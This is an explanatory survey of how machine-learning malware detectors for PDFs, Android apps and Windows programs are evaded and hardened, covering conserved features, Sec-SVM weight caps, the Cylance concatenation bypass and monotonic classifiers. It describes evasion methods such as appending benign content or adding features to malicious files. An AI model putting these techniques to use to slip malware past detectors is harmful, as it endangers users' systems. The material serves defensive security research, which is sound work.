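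That would be a poor tradeoff for a mail service. If 10 of every 1,000 PDF attachments were malicious, the detector would catch about 9 of them and flag about 40 harmless files.

An even simpler detector, which flags every PDF that contains JavaScript, also withstood EvadeML. It had the same 4% false positive rate and missed 14% of malware, so the eight features were slightly better than this single rule. Tong and colleagues considered both detectors impractical. Many of the features they left out are easy to forge, but those features also keep false positives near zero when attackers are not adapting.

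### Retraining with conserved features held fixed

Tong and colleagues' answer was to keep all the features and use the conserved ones to make adversarial retraining more realistic. The usual simulated attacker, which edits feature values rather than files, starts from the values x_M of a real malicious file and looks for altered values x that minimize

Q(x) = f(x) + λ Σ (xᵢ − x_M,ᵢ)²

where f(x) is the detector's malice score and λ is the price of a change. With yes-or-no features, the sum is simply the number of features changed. When λ is 0.005, the value that Tong and colleagues mostly used, the simulated attacker will make any single change that lowers the score by more than 0.005.

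One such change deletes the script that does the harm. A real attacker would have no use for the resulting file, but the simulation counts it as an evasion. Retraining on many examples like this teaches the detector to flag files that look much like ordinary documents. This is a milder form of what happened in the two-feature example, where the retrained classifier flagged everything.

The remedy is a single extra condition:

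xᵢ = x_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature i

The simulated attacker can still change thousands of features, but not the conserved ones. The table shows how well each form of training worked against EvadeML, including retraining on files EvadeML generated.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on simulated feature changes | The same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
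| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

For the structure-based detectors, the extra condition closed most or all of the gap between simulated changes and working attacks. With 100 test files, a difference of two or three points means little, but the improvements of 25 and 30 points are large.

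The choice of which features to hold fixed also affected robustness, but not consistently. Tong and colleagues tried holding only the JavaScript features fixed, as a human expert might, and SL2013's robustness rose from 87% to 100% while Hidost's fell from 100% to 53%. They have no firm explanation, and they list the effect of small changes to the set of fixed features as an open question.

PDFRate could resist EvadeML without the extra condition. Ordinary retraining on simulated changes raised the numerical version's robustness to the attack from 2% to 100%, so unrealistic simulations can still produce a strong defense.

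### The cost in false alarms

Retraining can make a detector useless in practice. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attempt on the Contagio files that raised the false positive rate to as much as 85%.

To show whether their own retraining made detection worse, Tong and colleagues report ROC curves and the area under each curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one. After ordinary retraining on simulated changes, the AUC stayed above 99% for both SL2013 and Hidost.

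That figure can hide a serious loss, because AUC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and a mail service can use only the lowest of them. A detector that caught nothing at false positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would still have an AUC of 99%. Hidost's detection rate dropped significantly at false positive rates below 1%. The numerical version of PDFRate, which ordinary retraining had made 100% robust, had a pronounced drop below 1.5%.

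Holding conserved features fixed reduced this loss of accuracy. SL2013's AUC was above 99.9%, with a slight loss at extremely low false positive rates. Hidost's AUC was about 99.8%, somewhat worse than after retraining on EvadeML itself. The yes-or-no version of PDFRate regained most of the accuracy it had lost through ordinary retraining, so conserved features improved only its accuracy.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, give clearer figures for this drawback. They tested a structure-based detector that Tong and colleagues had retrained with conserved features. On the Contagio files, it caught 99.75% of malware but wrongly flagged 4.96% of harmless files. On a newer collection of 21,000 malicious and 24,000 harmless files, it caught 97.31% of malware but wrongly flagged 12.59% of harmless files. Raising the detection threshold would reduce these false alarms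 but let more malware through.

Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to ordinary PDFs changing faster than malicious ones. If so, holding conserved features fixed does not prevent this kind of aging, because those features describe what attacks need, and a detector also has to recognize harmless documents.

### Retraining on the actual attack

EvadeML produces working files, so a designer could train on those instead of on simulated changes. Tong and colleagues did this with 40 malicious files and about ten rounds of retraining. SL2013 reached 96% robustness and Hidost 98%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. At false positive rates close to zero, Hidost caught slightly more malware than before.

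Training on the real attack looks like the better choice on these figures, but Tong and colleagues found a weakness in it when they tried other attacks. The table combines results from their paper and their conference slides.

| Attack | Detector | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on simulated changes | The same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for PDFRate | PDFRate, numerical | 6% | 100% | Not applicable |
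| Designed for PDFRate | PDFRate, yes-or-no | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Needs no knowledge of the detector | PDFRate, numerical | 32% | 100% | Not applicable |
| Needs no knowledge of the detector | PDFRate, yes-or-no | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Needs no knowledge of the detector | Structure-based | 28% | 47% | 97% |

(The yes-or-no version of PDFRate already resisted EvadeML, so its figures in the third column are for the original detector.)

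In another attack, a neural network chose which features to add. Most of the detectors hardened against EvadeML scored 0%, while those retrained with conserved features fixed scored 100%. Tong and colleagues did not build PDFs from the altered feature lists, but they treat the attack as realizable because it only adds features.

A detector trained on one attack program probably learns patterns specific to that program, much as a standard classifier learns the habits of past attackers. The simulated attacker is less realistic, but it tries any combination of changes that lowers the score, so the training data covers more of what a different attacker might do.

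The retest by Liu and colleagues is less favorable to conserved features. They used the same kind of attack as in the table's last row, where the structure-based detector scored 97%, but the retrained detector caught only slightly more than half of the files. The two teams used different attack files, which may explain some of the difference. The detector caught 94% and 71% under two simulated attacks that changed feature values directly.

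### A yes-or-no version of PDFRate

Tong and colleagues replaced each of PDFRate's 135 numbers with a yes or no, depending on whether the number was zero. Although they did not intend this change as a defense, it raised robustness against EvadeML from 2% to 100% without any retraining. The classifier remained accurate on ordinary files, with an AUC above 99.9%.

Tong and colleagues do not fully explain this. A likely reason is that an attacker can change a numeric feature in many small steps. Chen and colleagues point out that a simple change to a PDF can make one of PDFRate's counts enormous and shift many others. A yes-or-no feature changes only when something appears for the first time or disappears completely, and an attacker cannot remove what the attack needs.

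Yes-or-no features alone don't make a detector robust, since SL2013 and Hidost also use them and were easy to evade. PDFRate's new version also let through 16% of the files in the attack designed for PDFRate. Still, it shows that a designer can sometimes make a detector much more robust by changing how it records a feature, with little or no loss of accuracy.

### When the detector misreads the file

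A detector relies on software to extract features from a file, so it can miss a script that an attack needs if the extraction fails. Tong and colleagues found a flaw in the feature extractor in their copy of PDFRate. Attack files that exploited the flaw still contained everything the attack required, but the extracted features no longer showed it. The detector that used only conserved features caught none of these files.

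Whether a feature is conserved therefore depends on how it is measured as well as on the attack. The structure-based detectors had a related weakness because they record only a chosen set of common paths. The attack that needs no knowledge of the detector got a substantial share of its files past versions of these detectors that used only conserved features.

Liu and colleagues' tests suggest that parsing errors are common. They ran six widely used PDF parsers on some 65,000 files, and each parser failed on between 238 and 5,971 files. Malicious files are often malformed, and a PDF reader may still run the harmful part of a file that a detector's parser cannot process.

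The flaw affected detectors with a full set of features much less. The yes-or-no version of PDFRate caught 98% of the files after retraining with conserved features fixed, and 100% after ordinary retraining on simulated changes. The numerical version caught only 30% after retraining on EvadeML.

Oddly, a method built around conserved features survives an attack that disables them. During retraining, the simulated attacker keeps altering the other features, so the detector probably learns to use many of them in combination. Tong and colleagues suggest that conserved features may be only part of the solution.

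### Simulated changes and working attacks in other fields

Researchers keep using simulated feature changes because working attacks are slow to produce. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed both methods on Windows malware. Producing a working altered program took 45.3 seconds on average, more than 22,000 times as long as the 0.002 seconds for a simulated change.

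They then tested whether training on the attacks that are easier to generate protects against the realistic ones. The table shows the share of realistic attacks that each classifier still labelled correctly.

| Task | No extra training | Trained on unrealistic changes | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting traffic from a network of hijacked computers | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Detecting offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
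| Detecting Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

The traffic figures are for one of three datasets. In the other two, the untrained detector caught 71% and 85% of the attacks, and both kinds of training again raised this to 100%.

Simulated changes gave full protection in the first task, partial protection in the second and almost none in the third. Dyrmishi and colleagues increased the number of simulated changes for Windows malware from 1,500 to 6,000, but this did not help. Protection depended on whether the simulated changes moved the features in the same direction as the working attacks. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the score was between 0.88 and 0.97 for network traffic and 0.39 for Windows malware.

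In one of their experiments, adding realistic limits to a simulated attack did not help. They required the simulated attacker to respect known rules of the Windows program format, such as features that cannot change and totals that must add up. All of its altered examples obeyed the rules, yet training on them left the detector at 75.75%, slightly below where it started. Even under these rules, the simulated attacker changed mainly one small group of features, while the working attack changed many others.

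Tong and colleagues' condition may have worked better because it came from testing what attacks need to function. The two studies also used different file types, learning methods and attacks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Training on realizable attacks does not guarantee robustness either. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024, revised late 2025), a study of Android malware, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues found that such training helps preserve ordinary accuracy, but that its benefit for robustness depends on the data, the features and the type of classifier.

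### Guarantees against specific changes

Any form of retraining covers only attacks that someone thinks to simulate. Chen and colleagues instead trained a PDF detector to satisfy rules that a computer can check mathematically. One kind of rule requires the detector to keep flagging a malicious file whatever an attacker inserts into any one branch of the document's tree.

There are too many possible insertions to test individually. The branch for pages alone covers 1,195 of the detector's yes-or-no features, which allows 2^1,195 combinations. The method instead calculates a lower limit on the malice score across all the combinations at once. If that limit is above the threshold, no insertion covered by the rule can evade detection.

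This guarantee held for 92.27% of malicious test files, averaged over three rules. The detector's accuracy was 99.74%, with a false positive rate of 0.56%. Attackers could still evade it by making changes the rules didn't cover, but they needed more changes to do so. An improved version of EvadeML needed up to 21 times as many changes to a file as it did against the comparison detectors, and a version adapted to the rules needed up to 3.7 times as many.

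When Liu and colleagues tested a detector of this kind, it wrongly flagged 1.89% of harmless files in the Contagio collection and about 25% in the newer collection. A simulated attack that was not limited by the rules evaded it every time.

### New features instead of new training

Recent work has focused more on the features themselves. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that an attacker can change almost any feature of a program file by adding useless material. It therefore argues that designers should deal with evasion when they decide how to turn a file into features, because general-purpose learning methods don't take into account how programs work.

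Liu and colleagues designed new PDF features along similar lines. Their software translates each object into short, uniform lines of text, which a language model converts into numbers. A second model combines these numbers with a map of how the objects refer to one another. The idea is that a harmful object keeps its meaning and connections even when an attacker surrounds it with harmless material.

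The best version had 99.93% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.07% on the Contagio files. A working attack had got nearly half of its files past the detector with conserved features. The best version caught all of that attack's files, but it caught none of them without the map of references. It also caught 98% and 99% of the files in two simulated attacks.

A different version, which used a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, was the most accurate in both tests, at 99.99% on the Contagio files and 97.31% on the newer ones. But it caught less than a third of the working attack files, so a designer who chose by ordinary accuracy would have picked a much weaker detector.

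There are two reasons for caution about the robust version. First, its false positive rate rose to 4.77% on the newer files, and its language model had already processed unlabeled files from that collection during an earlier stage of training. A version whose language model had seen only the Contagio files wrongly flagged 8.6% of the newer harmless files and caught 42% of the working attack files. Second, the attack was fixed and took no account of the new detector. The simulated attacks responded to it but changed only the detector's internal map of a file and did not produce working PDFs. EvadeML would be a harder test because it adapts to a detector's scores and checks that each file still works.

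*PDFInspect* (2026) combines metadata, structural counts and a map of the document, and reaches 99.3% accuracy. It reports that its robustness is 10–20% better than that of the comparison detectors, and that metadata rules stop only blatant evasion.

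## Android malware detectors with evenly spread weights

Tong and colleagues made PDF detectors more robust by identifying which parts of a file an attack needs. Work on Drebin, a widely used detector of malicious Android apps, led to a simpler remedy that limits how much weight any single feature can have and doesn't require knowing what an attack needs.

### How Drebin scores an app

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) designed Drebin to inspect apps on the phone without running them. In their tests, it detected 94% of malware with few false alarms.

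Drebin reads an app's manifest and its code. The manifest is a file that lists the app's components, the hardware and permissions it asks for, and the events it responds to. The code reveals the sensitive system functions the app can call and the network addresses it contains. Each feature is a piece of text, such as the name of a permission, and has the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not.

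Like the early spam filters, Drebin is linear. It computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where xₖ is the value of feature k, wₖ is its weight, d is the number of features and b is a constant. It flags the app if f(x) is zero or more. A linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard learning method, sets the weights by minimizing

½ Σ wₖ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

Here yᵢ is 1 if training app i is malicious and −1 if it is harmless. The first sum penalizes large weights. The second penalizes apps that fall on the wrong side of the threshold, or on the right side by less than 1. C sets the balance between the two. The first sum does not cap the weights, so a very predictive feature can still end up with many times the weight of most others.

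### Why a few large weights are a weakness

In an invented example, a malicious app has ten suspicious features and b is −1. Two classifiers give the app the same score but spread the weight differently.

| | Uneven weights | Even weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the ten features | 2.5, 1.7 and eight of 0.1 | Ten of 0.5 |
| Score before the attack | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Score after one removal | 1.5 | 3.5 |
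| Score after two removals | −0.2 | 3.0 |
| Removals needed to pass as harmless | 2 | 9 |

Without an attack, the classifiers look equally good on this app. An attacker who knows the weights removes the features with the largest weights first, and gets past the first classifier after removing two of the ten. Adding features with negative weights also lowers the score, as innocent words do in a spam filter.

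Demontis, Melis and colleagues found this pattern in Drebin in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). One feature appeared in only 2.4% of malicious apps but had 0.25% of the total weight, 25 times what it would have had if the weight were spread equally across the 10,000 features they used. Their simulated attack changed this feature about 90% of the time.

### A cap on every weight

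Demontis and colleagues' remedy, Sec-SVM, minimizes the same quantity as Drebin's SVM but adds a condition:

lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ for every feature k

where lₖ and uₖ are the lowest and highest weights that feature k may have. The reason for the caps is that an attacker who changes K features can lower the score by at most the sum of the K largest weights, ignoring their signs. The average drop per change is therefore limited:

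[f(x) − f(x′)] / K ≤ (sum of the K largest |wₖ|) / K ≤ largest |wₖ|

Reducing the largest weight limits how much any one change can lower the score. In the example, the score is 4 and the largest weight is 0.5, so the attacker needs at least nine changes.

The bounds could differ from feature to feature, but Demontis and colleagues used the same pair for all of them. They chose the pair from nine combinations by maximizing A + λS, where A is the detection rate without an attack and S is the average detection rate under simulated attacks of increasing size. Zhang and colleagues used a similar sum to choose words for spam filters, but Demontis and colleagues set λ to only 0.01, so a gain of ten points in detection under attack would offset a loss of only a tenth of a point in detection without an attack.

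The chosen bounds allowed larger weights for signs of malice than for signs of harmlessness, so attackers gained more by removing suspicious features than by adding innocent ones. This difference probably helps the defender, because removing features from a working app is more likely to break it than adding them. Demontis and colleagues assumed that attackers could add any feature but remove only those in the code, since an app may stop working properly without a permission it has declared.

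Evenly spread weights take more memory and processing time than weights that are mostly zero, which is a drawback on phones. But a classifier with mostly zero weights, like a spam filter with a short word list, tends to be easier to evade. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tried a compromise that penalizes both the sum of the weights and the largest one. On spam and malicious PDFs, an SVM that penalized only the largest weight was the most robust to attack. The compromise was reasonably robust and used far fewer weights.

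### Measuring how evenly the weights are spread

The same paper measures weight evenness as

E = (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) / (d × largest |wₖ|)

E is 1 when all the weights are the same size and 1/d when only one is nonzero. In the example, E is 5 / (10 × 2.5) = 0.2 for the uneven classifier and 1 for the even one.

The published weight shares allow a rough estimate of E for the real detectors. One feature had 0.25% of Drebin's total weight, so Drebin's E can be no more than about 0.04. Among the features that attackers most often changed in Sec-SVM, the largest share was 0.04%, so its E can be no more than about 0.25. Sec-SVM's weights were much more even than Drebin's but still noticeably uneven.

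Evenness is only a partial guide to robustness, because it is calculated as if adding and removing features were equally possible. All ten weights in the example are positive, so an attacker who could only add features could not use them to evade either classifier, even though one has five times the evenness of the other. Demontis, Russu and colleagues encountered this limitation with PDF files, where they assumed that attackers could add keywords but not remove them. Their compromise classifier was harder to evade than a standard SVM, even though its weights were less even.

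Evenness may be a poor predictor of robustness even where attackers can do both, as Zhang and colleagues found with spam filters. One possible reason is that E ignores how far malicious items score above the threshold. An app that scores 1 takes fewer changes to disguise than one that scores 4, no matter how even the weights are.

### How the two detectors held up

The main test of Sec-SVM used 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did. Out of more than a million features, Demontis and colleagues kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between the two classes. Of these, 3,010 came from the manifest and 6,990 from the code.

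They repeated the experiment ten times and averaged the results. Each time, they drew 60,000 apps at random, trained the detectors on half of them and gave the other half to the simulated attacker. The remaining apps, nearly 67,000, served as the test set. They set every detector to a false positive rate of 1%.

A third detector averaged the weights of 50 SVMs, each trained on a random part of the data and half of the features. Earlier researchers had proposed this method to even out the weights. Without an attack, this detector had the highest detection rate, above 96%. Drebin and Sec-SVM were close behind, and the paper calls Sec-SVM's loss of detection slight. The paper shows the rates only as curves on a graph, without exact figures.

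The detectors differed far more when the attacker knew their weights. Drebin's detection rate dropped to 60% after two feature changes, while Sec-SVM's dropped that far after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues call this a roughly tenfold improvement, although the ratio is 7.5. The largest weight was about 2.5 in Drebin, 1 in the averaged detector and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

Sec-SVM's performance also declined more slowly than the others' when the attacker worked from an imitation of the detector, trained on the attacker's own 30,000 apps. Even so, the paper describes Sec-SVM's performance against both kinds of attacker as possibly "unsatisfying", and fifteen is a small number compared with 10,000 features. The paper suggests frequent retraining and more varied training data to make the current weights harder for attackers to learn.

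Changes that were not aimed at the detector did much less harm. Demontis and colleagues also tested about 10,500 malicious apps disguised with a commercial tool that developers normally use to protect their code from copying. Every detector still caught at least 90% of these apps. The tool altered a lot of code but left most of the manifest intact, and it did not target the features that Drebin relied on. Two well-chosen changes hurt Drebin more than all of the tool's changes, so a test with only generic disguises would have made Drebin look much more robust than it was.

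### A detector that reads only the manifest

Demontis and colleagues trained a version of Sec-SVM on only 10,000 manifest features, which the simulated attackers could not remove. Without an attack, it detected significantly less malware than the full version. It and the original Drebin were the two weaker detectors on the apps disguised with the commercial tool.

As with the eight-feature PDF detector, the features that the designers left out were easier to forge but carried information that the remaining ones could not replace.

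The manifest-only version also had a weakness that the PDF detector largely avoided. Even if attackers could not remove features from the manifest, they could still add permissions and other entries typical of harmless apps. The assumption that they could remove nothing also somewhat understated what attackers could do, because 8,904 of the 10,000 features were names of app components, and Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can change some of these names.

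### When malicious and harmless apps look the same

Capping a detector's weights slows attackers down but doesn't stop one who can keep making changes. In one simulated attack, the attacker didn't know the weights and made malicious apps resemble harmless ones, feature by feature. This took more changes than the better-informed attacks, but after enough of them the malicious and harmless apps had almost the same features, even though the attacker had removed nothing from the manifest.

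Demontis and colleagues concede that no learning method can separate malicious apps from harmless ones if their features are identical. Any rule would flag the same share of both, so a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would catch 1% of malware. Telling them apart requires measuring something else about the apps. A related limitation is that Drebin never runs apps, so it cannot examine harmful code that they download or decrypt after they start.

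It may be hard to make that many changes to an app without breaking it or leaving traces. Demontis and colleagues rely on this argument, but in their main attacks they altered feature values and did not build the modified apps. Their evidence is therefore stronger on how many changes an attacker needs than on how hard those changes are to make.

The bounds in Sec-SVM could allow larger weights for features that are harder to forge. Demontis and colleagues suggested this but treated all features as equally robust, because it may be very difficult to tell which ones are harder to change. As a result, Sec-SVM makes attackers change more features, but does not make the detector rely more on the features that are hardest to forge.

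### Newer tests on apps from later years

Researchers still commonly use Drebin's features. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes ELSA-RAMD, an open benchmark for robust Android detectors. One of its tracks uses these features and simulates an attacker who knows them.

Researchers now also pay more attention to time when testing detectors. Demontis and colleagues split their apps at random, so the detectors could train on apps newer than some of the test apps. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) warn that such splits can substantially inflate measured performance, because both harmless and malicious apps change over the years. *McNdroid* (2026) provides a benchmark covering 12 years of apps for studying these changes.

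Detectors need new labels to stay accurate, but labels are scarce. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates from the previous decade that up to 10,000 apps reach the Google Play store each day, while an average company can review only 80 samples by hand. Even a 1% false positive rate would produce up to 100 false alarms a day, more than such a company could check.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compared Drebin, Sec-SVM and later detectors on 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malicious. Each detector trained on apps from 2021 and then received 400 new labels a month, usually for the apps whose classification was least certain. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

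The simulated attackers could only add code, inserting up to 100 fragments from harmless apps into each malicious one. A fragment could add several features at once. Herzog and colleagues used earlier measurements to calculate how the fragments would change the features, without rebuilding the apps. In the table, "evaded" means the share of malicious apps that a detector caught before the attack and missed after it. The last two columns come from a separate test in which an attacker who knew the detector had altered every malicious app before it arrived, so the monthly labels included altered apps.

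| Detector | F1, no attack | Evaded, random additions | Evaded, attacker knows the detector | Evaded, with updates on altered apps | F1, with updates on altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5% | 66.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9% | 68.5% | 100% | 85.8% | 5.5% |
| RAMDA | 36.3% | 12.2% | 64.4% | 36.2% | 25.2% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 49.2% | 100% | 26.0% | 32.3% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38.4% |

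Sec-SVM's weight caps lowered F1 by 3.6 points when there was no attack and gave almost no protection against attacks. Even attackers who picked fragments at random, with no knowledge of the features, got about two-thirds of the apps past both Drebin and Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM did better than Drebin only when the monthly updates included altered apps, and even then it was of little use.

This is consistent with the original result, because a detector that lasts for fifteen changes instead of two can still fail after a hundred much larger ones. The caps on the weights also differed. Herzog and colleagues limited all weights to between −0.5 and 0.5, which was close to the best setting for ordinary detection. The original bounds were tighter for signs of harmlessness, the only features that help an attacker who cannot remove anything. A detector with those bounds might have lasted longer, but 100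 fragments would probably still have defeated it.

### How detection changed over time

All the F1 scores are low compared with the early results for Drebin. This is partly because Herzog and colleagues counted an app as malicious if as few as two scanners flagged it, which brings in more doubtful cases. But the apps also changed. MalSets, their detector, had an F1 of 76.9% in the first half of 2022, when they were choosing its settings, and averaged 38.4% over the next 30 months.

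Drebin's fixed list of features makes this worse. About the later apps, 85% of the distinct pieces of text that Drebin's software extracted had never appeared in the training year. A detector with a fixed list ignores all of them, including any that would reveal new malware. Even in the training year, the list of 10,000 features used for most of the detectors covered only about 28% of a typical app's features.

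MalSets uses a language model to turn every feature of an app into numbers, including features that didn't occur in training, so it needs no fixed feature list. A small neural network converts each feature's numbers into 200 signals, and MalSets keeps the highest value of each signal across the app. Adding a feature therefore can't lower any of these values. In Drebin and Sec-SVM, by contrast, innocent features can cancel suspicious ones because the detectors add up feature weights.

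This change alone did not stop attackers. A version with no restriction on how it combined the 200 signals had the highest F1 of any detector when there was no attack, 48.1%, but an attacker who knew the detector got 96.5% of the apps past it by adding code that raised signals it treated as signs of harmlessness. MalSets gives every signal a weight of zero or more, which makes it a monotonic classifier, meaning that adding a feature can never lower the malice score. This restriction removed the weakness completely but lowered F1 by almost ten points.

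The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove features. Demontis and colleagues' attack on Sec-SVM worked mainly by removing features, so the zeros in the table do not show how well MalSets would resist it. Herzog and colleagues did not test removal and describe it as an open problem.

### Robustness that has to survive updates

RAMDA and DRMD, two detectors based on neural networks, did much better than Sec-SVM in the last two columns of the table. RAMDA was designed to resist evasion, and it was the hardest to evade of the earlier detectors that are not monotonic. DRMD was not designed to resist evasion, and an attacker who knew the detector evaded it every time. The attacker's success rate fell to 26% when the apps DRMD trained on each month included altered ones, but this required analysts to label those apps correctly.

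A designer can also use adversarial retraining, which trains the detector on altered apps in advance. McFadden and colleagues hardened an Android detector this way with a new attack program that learns which changes to make. This reduced the success rate of both that program and an older one to below 17%. Hardening with the older program left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. PDF detectors trained on EvadeML were similarly weak against other attacks.

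The protection weakened as attackers became able to make kinds of changes that the designer had not included in training. Robustness also declined when McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors with newly labelled apps in the usual way, although ordinary detection recovered. An update method they designed for hardened detectors preserved both ordinary detection and robustness.

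## Windows malware detectors that count only signs of harm

MalSets never lets added code lower an app's malice score. Researchers had proposed the same rule for Windows malware in 2018, and a year later a commercial antivirus product failed in the way the rule prevents.

### The Cylance case

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, reported a weakness in CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. The company's summary, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a strong bias in favor of one video game. When the researchers added text from the game to malicious programs without changing the malicious code, the product missed all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

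The bias may have come from an effort to avoid false alarms. SC Media reported that Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's program files, perhaps because the product would otherwise have flagged them.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that it was a universal bypass. It said the method got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The CERT Coordination Center's public notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives a reported success rate of about 85% and a rate of 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even at 50%, an attacker would need little effort to find a version that worked.

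Cylance began sending out a fix three days after the report. The product now checked for attempts to manipulate its features, and the model could detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, a problem that Sec-SVM also addressed by capping weights. Cylance also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder, but thought attackers could almost certainly still tamper with the remaining features enough to fool the model. It based this judgment on how researchers had fooled neural networks in other fields, not on tests of the repaired product.

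### Why adding is easier than removing

Attackers can add unused text or code to a program as freely as they can to a PDF, but removing something may break the program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* points out that removing some of the system functions a program calls also requires its source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, cite a survey in which nine out of ten studies of PDF evasion only added material. Adding material was enough to evade detection, so attackers had no reason to try anything harder.

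Attackers also have a use for only one kind of mistake, since few people gain from making a harmless program look malicious.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, went through the features of an existing Windows detector and asked in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. Some examples show how they decided what to keep:

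| What the feature records | Easy for an attacker | Hard for an attacker | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System functions the program uses | Adding more | Removing one it needs | Keep |
| Files the program opens or changes | Adding more | Removing one it needs | Keep |
| A trusted company's digital signature | Removing it | Obtaining it | Keep, but record its absence |
| Packing, which hides a program's contents | Starting to pack, or switching packers | Giving up packing | Keep as one feature for all packers |
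| Network addresses the program contacts | Changing them | Nothing | Drop |
| Descriptive data in the file's header | Changing it | Nothing | Drop |

They kept eight of the 13 categories, one of them only in part, and about 100,000 of the 200,000 features. They made these judgments by reasoning about how malware works, without experiments like the ones Tong and colleagues ran on real files.

### A score that can only rise

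A monotonic classifier f satisfies one condition:

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

In a linear classifier, this means no weight is negative. Incer and colleagues used many small decision trees, and their training software limited the values in each branch so that raising a feature could never lower the score.

If a detector flags program x, then the score f(x) is at or above the threshold. An attacker who can only raise features produces a program x′ with f(x′) ≥ f(x), so the detector flags x′ too. Unlike the protection from Sec-SVM's caps, this guarantee holds however much the attacker adds, even if they know every detail of the detector.

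An invented example with three yes-or-no features shows the benefit and drawback of the guarantee. Feature A means that the program is packed, B that it sets itself to start with the computer, and C that it contains text typical of well-known software. A and B are signs of harm, and C is a sign of harmlessness.

| Features present | Malicious programs | Harmless programs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, without C | 600 | 1 |
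| A and B, with C | 0 | 9 |
| Either A or B, without C | 350 | 9 |
| Either A or B, with C | 0 | 81 |
| Neither A nor B | 50 | 900 |

A standard classifier might compute 2A + 2B − 4C and flag any program that scores 2 or more. It detects 95% of the malware and has a false positive rate of 1%. If every attacker adds C, none of their programs scores above zero, and the detection rate falls to zero.

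A monotonic classifier cannot subtract anything for C, so it computes 2A + 2B. With the threshold still at 2, it detects 95% of the malware but wrongly flags 10% of harmless programs. Raising the threshold to 4 brings the false positive rate back to 1% but lowers detection to 60%, whether or not attackers add C.

An attacker can still evade this classifier by removing A or B from a program that has both, or by keeping the behavior but disguising it, for example by changing startup settings in a way the detector does not record. A plain count of changes is again misleading, because it gives a hardness of evasion of 0.60 for the monotonic rule with the higher threshold and 0.95 for the standard rule.

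A monotonic classifier can still use evidence of harmlessness if that evidence is hard to forge. If C is something attackers cannot easily add, such as a trusted company's signature, the designer can replace it with its opposite, D, which is 1 when the signature is missing. A classifier that computes 2A + 2B + 4D and flags programs at 6 or more makes the same decisions as the standard one, with 95% detection and 1% false positives. It is also monotonic, because an attacker can remove a signature but not obtain one.

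### What the guarantee cost in a large test

Incer and colleagues tested the idea on 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between 2011 and 2014. They counted a program as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000.

On average, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier that used all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 points the cost of security. The difference ranged from 8 points in July 2013 to 20 in June 2014.

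The researchers did not attack either classifier in this test. The case for the monotonic one rests on the proof and on their judgment of which changes are easy. They cite earlier work on the ordinary approach, in which an attacker who knew the model needed to change only five features on average.

The proof also does not guarantee that the classifier will detect new malware. A monotonic classifier trained in November 2013 detected 61.6% of the malware that came next, but only 35.8% of the malware from June 2014, even though its false positive rate had risen from 1.1% to 2.1%. The ordinary classifier's detection rate also fell, from 73.7% to 47.3%, so both needed regular retraining.

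### Neural networks without negative weights

Fleshman and colleagues applied the same principle to neural networks. After each training step, their method sets any negative weight to zero. The network still trains on harmless programs and uses them to set its threshold, but it cannot learn to lower a program's score for harmless content.

Two detectors were trained on two million files and tested on 80,000. One was MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and the other was a simpler model that looks for short byte sequences. The attacker knew each model completely but could only add material to a file.

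| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Detection rate, no attack | Evasion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, no negative weights | 89.4% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
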